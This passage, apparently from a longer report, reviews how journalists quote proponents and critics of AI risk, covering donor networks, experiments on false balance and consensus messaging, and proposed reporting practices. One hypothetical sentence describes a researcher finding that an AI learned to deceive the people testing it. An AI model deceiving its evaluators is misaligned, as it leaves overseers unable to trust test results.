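Weiss-Blatt's main criticism of reporters is that when they quote a warning about AI, they rarely mention that many such warnings come from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, or that a few rich donors pay for much of the work. She holds three donors responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom an American jury convicted of fraud in 2023. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, so readers should not think of it as a small charity when it lobbies in Washington.

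Weiss-Blatt is right that shared ideas and funding matter. Agreement among six alarmed experts is weaker evidence than six separate judgments if all six learned the argument on the same website and draw their salaries from the same donor. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. He wrote in 2024 that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from the site.

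Habryka's remark also casts doubt on her claim that optimists build AI while doomsayers try to stop them. If he is right, the same ideas shaped many of the builders. Naming donors can make the two camps even harder to tell apart. The institute's half a billion dollars, for example, came from Buterin, who wanted to speed up protective technology and be careful with the rest.

Describing a network also doesn't answer the arguments its members make. Suppose a foundation that fears AI pays a researcher, Lena, who reports that an AI learned to deceive the people testing it. Her salary is a good reason to check the experiment, and another laboratory can repeat it. If that laboratory gets the same result, the source of the money no longer matters much. Suppose instead that Lena tells a reporter there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and gives no reasons. Readers can then judge the estimate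 only by how far they trust Lena, so who pays her is among the most useful things they could learn. Weiss-Blatt says she wants reporters to place warnings in context, not denounce them all. That is a fair request, but her remark that the validity of the claims hardly matters goes well beyond it.

The same scrutiny should apply to people who profit from AI. Vicsek and colleagues found the most favourable coverage where everyone quoted had a stake in the tool under discussion. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that promises of utopia are also flawed, and concentrates on the warnings because she thinks they currently do more harm. But a chief executive who forecasts abundance has a financial stake in AI, and there is far more money on that side. OpenAI raised 6.6 billion dollars in one funding round in October 2024, about ten times the Future of Life Institute's windfall. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried,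 the three donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, also invested in Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI, so a reporter who described them only as funders of the warnings would leave out their stake in the business.

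## Does the choice of voices change what audiences believe?

Critics who complain about loaded labels, weak spokespeople and unmentioned donors assume that readers would believe something different if reporters did better. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly on climate change, vaccines and economics. Their experiments show fairly clearly that quotations can mislead readers about what experts think, but it is much less certain that they change readers' own views.

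### One comment from each side

False balance might mislead readers only because most stories don't report how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested whether it still misleads people who have the exact numbers. He asked Americans to estimate the scores of ten unnamed films from 2013 on Metacritic, a website that combines critics' reviews into a score out of 100. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. For each film, participants saw a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews.

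One group saw only the table. Another also read short excerpts from the film's most positive and most negative reviews, and was told that Koehler had picked the extremes. Two extreme reviews add almost no information to a full count, so both groups should have given similar scores. He ran the experiment three times.

| Round | Participants | Gap between good and mediocre films, table only | Gap, table and two excerpts | Effect size (d) |
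|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 195 | 35.4 points | 34.3 points | 0.29 |
| Second | 300 | 33.2 points | 32.8 points | 0.35 |
| Third | 301 | 35.1 points | 30.5 points | 0.59 |

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Koehler calculated d after adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, so d can be noticeable even when the gap in points barely changes. In the third round, participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film, which made sure they had read it. Koehler suspects that the effect would be stronger in real news, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background figure.

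After the third round, people who had read the extreme reviews rated the critics' agreement about one standard deviation lower than people who had seen only the tables. But the question was about the reviews they had just seen, and they had read ten pairs chosen to clash, so their answer was partly accurate. Koehler also dropped 56 of the 796 participants, some for failing an attention check and some for barely separating good films from mediocre ones. Because he was also measuring how well people separated the films, dropping the worst performers could have pushed the results either way.

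His other experiment used a panel of leading American economists. He recruited 402 people and analysed the responses of 393. Each saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. The panel was nearly united on two of the statements and split on the other two. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. On one of the split statements, that automation was a central reason for stagnant wages, 40 percent agreed, 35 percent were uncertain and 24 percent disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each side.

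Participants estimated how likely it was that two economists picked at random from the panel would share an opinion. The correct answer, calculated from the table, is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87 percent, for the carbon tax and about 34 percent for automation. Participants also rated how much the panel agreed and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement.

Koehler combined the three answers and found that the comments made the near-unanimous panels look less united but hardly affected how people saw the split ones. People who read the comments were also less inclined to think that the near-unanimous panels agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was modest, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. On the question about 20 more economists, it was too weak to tell from chance,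 perhaps because people could read that answer almost directly from the table. Showing the table before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

Koehler offers several explanations for why the comments made people less sensitive to the count. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know the experimenter picked it for being unusual. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew the researchers had chosen him for being exceptionally cruel. Two opposed comments may also lead people to think of opinion as two categories and guess that it is split roughly evenly, or the disagreement may make the whole matter seem uncertain. Any uninformative text might also weaken the effect of good information. Koehler thinks this less likely, because two typical reviews didn't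 harm people's judgement as clearly as two extreme ones did. But the group that read typical reviews fell between the other two groups and didn't differ reliably from either, so his data can't rule it out.

### Does stating the consensus repair the damage?

Megan Imundo and David Rapp of Northwestern University (2021) tested the same problem on climate change in three experiments. Participants saw a contrarian's statement dismissing climate change, such as "climate change is not a problem", either alone or beside a climate scientist's argument. Both versions lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference.

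Some participants then read a statement emphasising how widely experts agree. This reduced the weight they gave to the contrarian, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). In the university's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp said, "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up". Neither article gives the number of participants or the size of the reduction. The contrarian's expertise may also matter a little, since a small experiment can easily miss a small difference.

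This result and Koehler's seem to conflict, but they can both be true if a consensus statement repairs part of the damage that contrarian views do. Koehler gave all his participants the exact count and added comments for some, who were misled despite having the count. Imundo and Rapp showed contrarian views and then added a consensus statement for some participants, which did some good.

The form of the statement may matter too. Koehler cites an experiment by Graham Dixon and colleagues on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which figures on expert agreement protected people's own beliefs better when shown with a photograph of scientists. Other results he cites are mixed. In one study, reading two conflicting news articles made people less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about another.

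### From the experts' opinion to the reader's own

A reader can learn that most experts hold a view without adopting it. But the "gateway belief" model predicts that telling people that scientists agree raises their estimate of the agreement, and that this higher estimate strengthens their own beliefs and worry, which increases their support for action.

Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and two colleagues published the best-known test of this question in 2015. They randomly assigned 1,104 Americans to 11 groups. Ten groups saw some version of the message that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and the eleventh read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, and the researchers reported that the message had increased belief in climate change and support for action.

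The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed their data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017) and confirmed only the first link in the chain. People who saw the message gave estimates of the agreement among scientists that were 12.8 percentage points higher than the eleventh group's. On a 0–100 scale, however, their belief that climate change is happening was only 1.3 points higher, and their support for action differed by 2.5 points. Each of these two smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Kahan argued that the original paper had hidden this by pooling the two groups' answers on everything except the scientists' agreement. Its statistical model also linked the message only to that estimate. The later links were correlations between beliefs, the weakness the experiment was supposed to avoid.

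Van der Linden and colleagues replied that Kahan should have compared how much each person's answers changed, which is a more sensitive test than comparing answers afterwards. They found that 50 percent of people who saw the message changed their views on whether humans cause climate change by more than the median, against 35 percent of those who did not. For support for action, the figures were 40 and 21 percent. They also argued that a message can work through a chain of beliefs even if its total effect is too small to detect.

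Suppose the message raises a person's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points, each of those points adds 0.1 to the person's own belief, and each point of belief adds 0.5 to support for action. Belief then rises by 1.3 points and support by 0.6. Kahan's figures imply a margin of error for belief of about five points either way, partly because the group that saw no message was so small, so his result is compatible with both no effect and the effect the model predicts.

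In *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden's team repeated the test on a larger sample of 6,301 Americans, and the results supported the model. Other researchers showed the 97 percent message to 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected their estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.47), but it moved their own beliefs by only 0.06 to 0.10 and their worry by about 0.05, and it had no direct effect on support for public action.

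Even in a large sample, the model has a weakness, because the researchers randomly decide who sees the message but not whose estimate of agreement rises. Participants who accept the 97 percent figure may simply be more obliging, and may raise their other answers too. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint, defends the method against a related charge, that people only repeat the number they have just read. It reports that the message corrects misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97 is discounted as repetition or a wish to please. People who answer exactly 97 also change their own beliefs slightly more than others. That counts against mere memory, but obliging participants would be expected to do the same.

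*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, starts from the idea that people also learn what climate scientists are like from a consensus message. Newspaper reports of broad agreement among AI researchers might likewise change how readers see the researchers. A suspicious reader, for example, might conclude that they all want funding.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway model to AI in two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Messages about scientific consensus led participants to perceive more agreement among scientists, which made their beliefs about AI more favourable and gave them more hope. These changes in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked more through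 beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and more through hope among people who trusted them to do so.

The abstract reports only these indirect effects and gives neither their size nor the number of participants, so the climate dispute fully applies here. The experiments also concern "socially good" uses of AI. A newspaper can't use the same method for transformative AI because there is no comparable consensus to report.

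People do follow apparent agreement on subjects other than science. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans each judged 60 real claims after reading mock social-media posts that agreed or disagreed with one another, and almost all of the participants moved towards the consensus. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is.

### What headlines about extinction do

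Many critics of AI safety worry that stories about extinction distract the public from harm that AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

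The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines, compared with those who read none.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
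| How large the impact of immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.*

Stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and some changes went the other way. In May, that concern fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

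The paper's title is a little stronger than its results justify. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the supposed distraction would build up over months. They also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could give both mass unemployment and extinction a nine, whereas newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time and have to prioritise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

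A live event can have a much larger effect, at least on the people who choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took part in a conversation with an opposing side and answered questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 audience members who answered the same survey before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

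The Harvard survey had no comparison group and can't show whether a milder speaker would have changed newcomers' views less. People may also have answered as they thought the organisers hoped, and nobody asked them again a month later. The contrast between newcomers and experts is still suggestive, because most newspaper readers are newcomers. If one persuasive proponent can change the views of newcomers but not experts, the choice of proponent matters most for newcomers, who are least able to judge whether that person is typical.

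*AI x-risk in the news*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, measured people's concern before and after they read or watched news coverage, including a piece by Yudkowsky in *Time*. An item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and the study suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist* and *Time*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But the speaker, outlet, length and argument all varied between items, so any of them could explain the differences in effect.

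### A year of ChatGPT news in the Netherlands

Experiments show how a text can affect people who have to read it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) instead studied what people took from news they chose themselves. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same people repeatedly over that period. Their main analyses cover 1,212 people in the first survey and 750 in the last.

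The researchers had no record of what people had read, so they estimated it. For each person, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey. To measure tone, they multiplied this by the articles' average tone, which software had scored from −1 to 1, and added up the results for all the outlets. For example, someone who read a newspaper five days a week would get 10 points from it (5 × 20 × 0.1) if it had published 20 articles with an average tone of 0.1.

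The news did spread awareness. The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 percent in January and February to 88 percent in September and October. Among people who hadn't yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54 percent of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure.

People whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT did not come to expect worse effects on society, and people whose newspapers used stronger language did not come to expect larger effects. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average answer stayed between 3.3 and 3.6. The researchers had been looking for a moral panic but found no signs of one in the press or the public.

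The null result fits an old idea in media research, that news influences which topics people think about more than it influences their opinions. But the result is weaker than it looks. People reported their reading habits only once, in an earlier survey, and a subscriber who skips the technology pages would count as exposed. Errors like these tend to hide real effects. The press also didn't become more negative over the year, so readers had little change to respond to. And the four-week window before the July and August survey probably missed much of the coverage of the extinction statement, which came out at the end of May.

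The study also did not record who was speaking, so a sentence praising ChatGPT would have scored the same whether the praise came from Altman or a teacher.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied which proponent or critic represents a view of AI. The closest is probably a test on 2,142 Americans by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, and it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But the test compared two professions using unnamed speakers, so the result may not hold for a well-known scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of articles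 about the risk but not the speaker.

The climate experiments can't fill the gap in evidence about AI, because they depend on a settled majority of experts. When 97 percent of experts agree, it is easy to recognise coverage that distorts their views. Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI run from zero to near certainty, with no comparable consensus. The closest match in Koehler's work is the statement about automation, on which the economists were divided, and the comments did little to distort people's perception of divided panels. A story that quotes a proponent and a critic may therefore give a fair idea of *how much* experts disagree about transformative AI.

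Quoting two opposing experts could still mislead readers about how expert opinion is distributed. If two quotations make people picture two camps, readers who see only Yampolskiy and LeCun quoted may overlook the many researchers whose views fall between theirs. Some questions about AI also have a clear majority answer among experts, such as Field's question of whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A story that gave both answers equal space could be accused of false balance.

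The missing experiment could use the opening story about a company that plans to build superintelligent machines. Every participant would read the same 600 words, apart from two quotations. The proponent would be a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, a campaigner who thinks it nearly certain, or a chief executive who promises abundance. The critic would be an economist who expects slow change, a computer scientist who thinks current methods are a dead end, or an ethics researcher who thinks the whole aim is wrong. Pairing each proponent with each critic gives nine versions. Half of the participants would also read a sentence on how expert opinion is distributed, which brings the total to 18.

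Some participants should read the same words attributed to different speakers, to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. It would be wrong to attribute invented quotes to real people, so this part would need either positions that several real experts have expressed or fictional experts with realistic careers.

The experimenters could ask participants to imagine 100 AI researchers and sort them into bands, from those who see no chance of catastrophe to those who are almost certain of it. Asking whether experts agree would be too crude a measure. They could then compare each person's answer with the results of a real survey. They would also ask for the participant's own estimate and views on regulation, and repeat all the questions some months later, because in a climate experiment that Kahan cites, the change in people's beliefs had vanished after six months.

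Detecting small effects takes many participants. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.3, like the smallest in Koehler's film experiments, that is about 180 people per group. For 0.1, about the size of the effect of consensus messages on climate beliefs, it is 1,600. Because each participant helps test the proponent, the critic and the added sentence at once, 4,800 people would be enough to compare the three proponents in pairs. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many for their June experiment. Testing whether the added sentence cancels a small effect would take several times more.

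Each role would also need several speakers. If Yudkowsky were the only alarmed campaigner, the experiment would measure how readers respond to him in particular, and a reporter choosing between two other campaigners would learn very little from it.

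## Which reporting practices would represent both sides more accurately?

Reporters have to write their next stories without waiting for that experiment. They can already use published advice, most of it about whom to distrust, and one large broadcaster has counted its contributors for years and published the results. The best argument for most of the other practices is that they prevent a distortion where it arises.

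### The advice in print

The best-known list of mistakes in AI reporting is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which two Princeton computer scientists drew from more than 50 stories in five outlets. Some of the mistakes concern sources. Reporters treat a company's staff, or the researchers who built a tool, as neutral. They leave the expert who sees problems until the end of the story, or call that expert a "skeptic" and ignore the argument. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduces the list, identifies 19 faults in a 2019 *New York Times* feature on Bakpax, a homework-marking service that closed in May 2022. The reporter had relied almost entirely on company spokespeople.

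Weiss-Blatt ends her Freethink essay with four steps for reporters. When a story raises fears of AI getting out of control, she advises them to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She also advises them to avoid presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, to stop describing it in human terms, and to prefer balanced voices with evidence to the loudest ones.

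The Reuters Institute asks journalists to call a wider range of academics, especially independent ones. Its lists of leading scholars include many whom the news never mentioned, and they had 55 percent of all the citations on the British list and 52 percent on the American one.

| Advice | Whose claims reporters should check | Whom they should quote more |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Companies and the people who built the tool | Experts who can explain its limits |
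| Weiss-Blatt | People who warn of catastrophe, and their funders | Balanced voices who give evidence |
| Reuters Institute | Companies, and academics with company ties | A wider range of independent academics |

A newsroom that adopted only Weiss-Blatt's list, or only Kapoor and Narayanan's, would scrutinize only half of its sources. Neither list includes a way to find out whom a group would accept as its spokesperson, or a recommendation that reporters say how many experts hold a view.

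Newer guidance hasn't filled the gap. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) found in May that journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards for covering AI, so reporters were making up their own. Guidance that the Columbia Journalism Review published in July covers newsrooms' own use of AI. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints the 2022 checklist.

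### Write the claim before choosing the person

Before calling anyone, a reporter can write down the claim that the quotation has to support. A quote from Yudkowsky is enough to support "Yudkowsky expects everyone to die", but "AI researchers expect everyone to die" would require a survey, and no survey supports it. A reporter who picks the famous person first can easily slip from the first claim to the second.

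Reporters can represent researchers' views more accurately by attributing them only to the people they interviewed. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026), an editor at the American broadcaster recalls a story by Huo Jingnan about the outside evaluators who test AI models before release. Huo told listeners that "all the researchers I talked to" thought the results predicted a model's behaviour poorly. "Researchers say" would have attributed that view to the whole profession.

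Journalists should also specify which technology a written claim is about. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center complained at a conference in March, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), that journalists write about AI without explaining which AI they mean. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the Bakpax feature cited a study as evidence that machine-learning systems teach better than human tutors, but the study never mentions machine learning.

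A written claim also makes it easier to ignore the speaker's manner and lifestyle, which have no bearing on questions such as when AI will outperform engineers. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal uses "the Weirdo Argument" to describe the common mistake of dismissing warnings about AI because many of the people who give them live unconventionally. Singal, who discloses donating to effective altruism, adds that this mistake favours people with better media training, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has more reason than almost anyone to play down the danger.

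The practice takes a few minutes, but the reporter can lose a story, because some claims don't hold up once they are written down. Nobody seems to have measured how much the practice improves coverage.

These practices still allow a profile of one person. A magazine can publish 5,000 words about Yudkowsky, including his odd habits, as long as it describes only him. The profile becomes misleading when a headline or linking sentence extends the description to "the doomers". Editors usually write the headlines, so the reporter should send them the story's claim along with the story.

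### Ask the group

A reporter can write to several members of a group and ask whom they regard as a fair representative. This distinguishes acceptance by the group from fame, which coverage of the Singularity confused for years. The evidence for this practice is indirect. The Reuters Institute found that scholars' citations, a rough measure of how useful colleagues find their work, did not predict who appeared in the news. This suggests that reporters rarely get names from scholars' colleagues, but it doesn't show that coverage would improve if they did.

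A group may nominate its smoothest advocate and leave the reporter doing its publicity, but much depends on the question. The invented club that discusses superintelligent machines would answer "Who should speak for you?" with Omar, its elected chair, who wants regulation, a minority view among members. Asked "Who could explain what most members think, including those you disagree with?", they would more likely suggest Ruth. Asked "Whom do outsiders wrongly take to be typical?", they would name Felix, who cashed in his pension. The reporter may still quote Felix, but can now explain that he isn't typical.

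Reporters should ask members of each side separately who argues their case best, and should include some members who have quarrelled with one another. It also helps to ask critics and proponents who argues best for the other side. Opponents may name someone easy to beat, so their answer is most useful when it matches the members' own.

Communities without membership lists are harder to sample. A reporter who asks one researcher for names, then asks those people for more, may reach only a single circle of friends, much as the journalists Gans watched kept finding people like themselves. Starting from several unconnected places, such as a conference programme and the signatures on two rival letters, reduces the risk.

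All this takes too long for a Sunday shift. A reporter who covers AI regularly can do it in a quiet week, keep the list and renew it every year or so. If members can't agree on anyone, that is worth mentioning in the story.

### Quote the arguments within each side

A story with one proponent and one critic leaves out the disputes among proponents and among critics. Scott Alexander shares Yudkowsky's fear but doubts his account of a sudden leap, while Yann LeCun and Daron Acemoglu are sceptical for very different reasons. Including such disputes makes it harder to treat a weak argument as the whole group's case, and keeps two people who share a premise from appearing to represent the full range of opinion.

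People within a company disagree too. At the same March conference, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recommended talking to the lowest-paid workers, such as those who label data and moderate content. She finds that other reporters often forget these workers, and that they may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues. They may know how much human work goes into a product that its maker calls automatic, though they can't say when superintelligence will arrive.

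Some advice works against this practice. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) lists seven questions that it says every journalist covering the subject should be able to answer. The first concerns TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which Torres regards as the worldview that started the race to superintelligence. Torres belonged to the movement for ten years, and its history helps explain why people who build AI and people who fear it share so many ideas. Torres also argues that even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted could end the human species, because some of them hope that posthuman beings will succeed us. Most stories leave this argument out.

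Torres groups Nick Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo, Nate Soares and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, in one movement with the founders of AI companies. Soares wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while the companies are trying to build it. A reporter who treated the acronym as naming a single camp would miss its most important disagreement.

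The main difficulty is space. Three quotations can't cover two disputes, so the reporter will often have to paraphrase a view in one sentence, such as "Others who share this fear think it will come more slowly." A paraphrase is less vivid than a quotation, and a hurried editor can easily cut it.

### Print the spread of opinion, with the question

Weight-of-opinion reporting gives the number of experts who hold each view alongside the views themselves. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, a 2016 University of Waterloo article by Derek Koehler, names the BBC among the news organisations that have adopted it. Koehler calls it "an imperfect remedy" because his participants misjudged how far experts agreed even when they had the exact figures. Reporters can reinforce the figures by quoting people with common views as well as those with outlying ones.

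An editorial from October shows how little readers learn without the figures. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) states that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus" and names three reports in support. It gives no numbers from them and doesn't make clear what the experts would have to agree on. Most of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 would say that extinction is not likely, but at least half would put the chance at 5 percent or more. Both findings fit "no consensus", yet a government would act on them very differently.

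A usable sentence gives the number, the question, the date and who replied:

> In late 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median estimate was 5 percent, and more than a third of the researchers said 10 percent or more.

That takes 38 words, or about 5 percent of an 800-word story. The reporter also has to find the survey and read its wording, which is slow only the first time.

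Majorities can be wrong, and in a field that moves this fast they can be wrong within weeks, as the forecasting panel was about software tasks in the spring of 2026. Reporters can date the figure so that readers know how far to discount it, and add what has happened since. A newspaper can print the spread of expert views without endorsing the majority. It can also give most of a story to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027, provided it says that few surveyed experts agreed and explains why this person thinks they are mistaken.

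Another complaint is that many AI researchers have never studied the risk of extinction. A specialist in image recognition has no special insight into it, and most of the experts in Field's survey barely knew a basic term of AI safety. But polling only people who have studied the danger skews the result the other way, because many of them chose their careers after deciding that it was serious. Reporters can print both figures, 5 percent for researchers in general and 25 percent for the leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security, and briefly note each group's weakness. Readers then learn that the people who think most about the danger rate it higher, and can decide how far expertise or self-selection explains that.

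When no survey has covered a question, it is more honest for a reporter to write "three of the five economists I called" than "experts say".

### Disclose money on every side

One practice is for reporters to ask every source who pays them and what they own that would gain or lose value if people believed them. Weiss-Blatt asks the first question of people who warn about AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of company staff. Asking everyone both questions also keeps the answers from reading as accusations. The best support comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who found far more favourable coverage where every source had a stake in the tool.

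In a Reuters Institute interview, the journalist Garance Burke, who worked on the AI chapter of the Associated Press's style guide, recommends asking who makes money from a model and who may suffer from it. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who thinks reporters tend instead to repeat whatever a model's producer says and become "a PR machine themselves".

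Experienced writers disagree about what a financial interest implies. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic*, told The Objective that Dario Amodei believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear and isn't making it up to sell a product. The writer and podcaster Ed Zitron thinks companies have every incentive to mislead reporters. Both can be right, since people can sincerely believe claims that also benefit them financially. When reporters disclose the incentive, readers can judge the speaker's sincerity for themselves.

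News outlets now need the same scrutiny. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he describes as close to the AI safety movement, will fund coverage of AI in mainstream and independent newsrooms until the end of 2027. On the other side, Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts OpenAI's gifts to American newsrooms at $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel, who ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wouldn't refuse such money, but he wants newsrooms that use it for AI projects to name the company it came from, not just an intermediary. He discloses that two of the intermediaries have hired him as a consultant.

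NPR partly disclosed who funds its AI coverage. When it interviewed its own AI editor in October, the presenter said on air that the Tarbell Center had just given NPR a grant for this coverage, and the editor explained that funders neither choose nor see the stories. Neither of them said where Tarbell gets its money. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded under the name Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of that.

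According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a journalist whose salary Tarbell paid wrote for NBC News about complaints that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute partly funds Tarbell. The disclosure was true and relevant, but it named one of the smaller donors, which supplied less than 1 percent of the money in the database.

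Two smaller outlets have written rules on disclosure. Transformer, an AI publication owned by Tarbell, promises a disclosure whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works there. That wording wouldn't require one for an interview with a researcher whose institute depends on grants from the same funder. Platformer's *Ethics policy* covers more. Its founder, Casey Newton, is engaged to a man who works at Anthropic, and links to a full account of the relationship at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry.

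A disclosure about a source in a news story takes perhaps a dozen words. It should accompany the person's argument, not replace it.

### Look up what the source said before

Reporters can search for a source's earlier forecasts in a few minutes, and doing so corrects the advantage that confident sources have in interviews. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen quotes Timnit Gebru's complaint that news organisations hype AI "without even looking into their archives". Kao similarly said in March that reporters write up announcements and rarely check later whether the promises came true.

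Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to confront people with their own words. She would tell Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that he claims to worry only about the next generation of models, then ask about lobbying to ban earlier ones. That is a fair question, and a chief executive who missed a promised product date should be asked about it too.

Critics have track records too. In a September 2022 checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan cited a *New York Times* sentence predicting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational" as an example of unjustified claims about the future. ChatGPT appeared two months later. Their objection that the article offered no evidence still stands, but a reader of the checklist might have concluded that the prediction was foolish.

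A reporter can mislead by mentioning only some of a forecaster's predictions. If a forecaster has made 20 dated predictions, 12 right and 8 wrong, and the story gives two of them picked at random, the chance is 35 percent that both were right and 15 percent that both were wrong. So about half the time, the story will make the forecaster look either always right or always wrong. The full record is fairer and takes only a few words, such as "right on 12 of 20 dated forecasts since 2015".

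Checking records can also be unfair to people who make specific forecasts, because someone who never gives a date can't miss one. The story should therefore mention when a source has no record to check. Changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates later and then earlier, and published their reasons each time. Weiss-Blatt would probably call that moving the goalposts, but that criticism is fair only if the forecaster hides the old date or can't explain the new one.

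Old statements sometimes conflict in ways that only the source can resolve. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news story from November, gives Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as 10 to 20 percent, while the list used for the academic paper on p(doom) gives it as about 50 percent. He may have been answering different questions, or have changed his mind. A reporter who finds both figures should ask him about the difference before printing either.

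### Keep a running count

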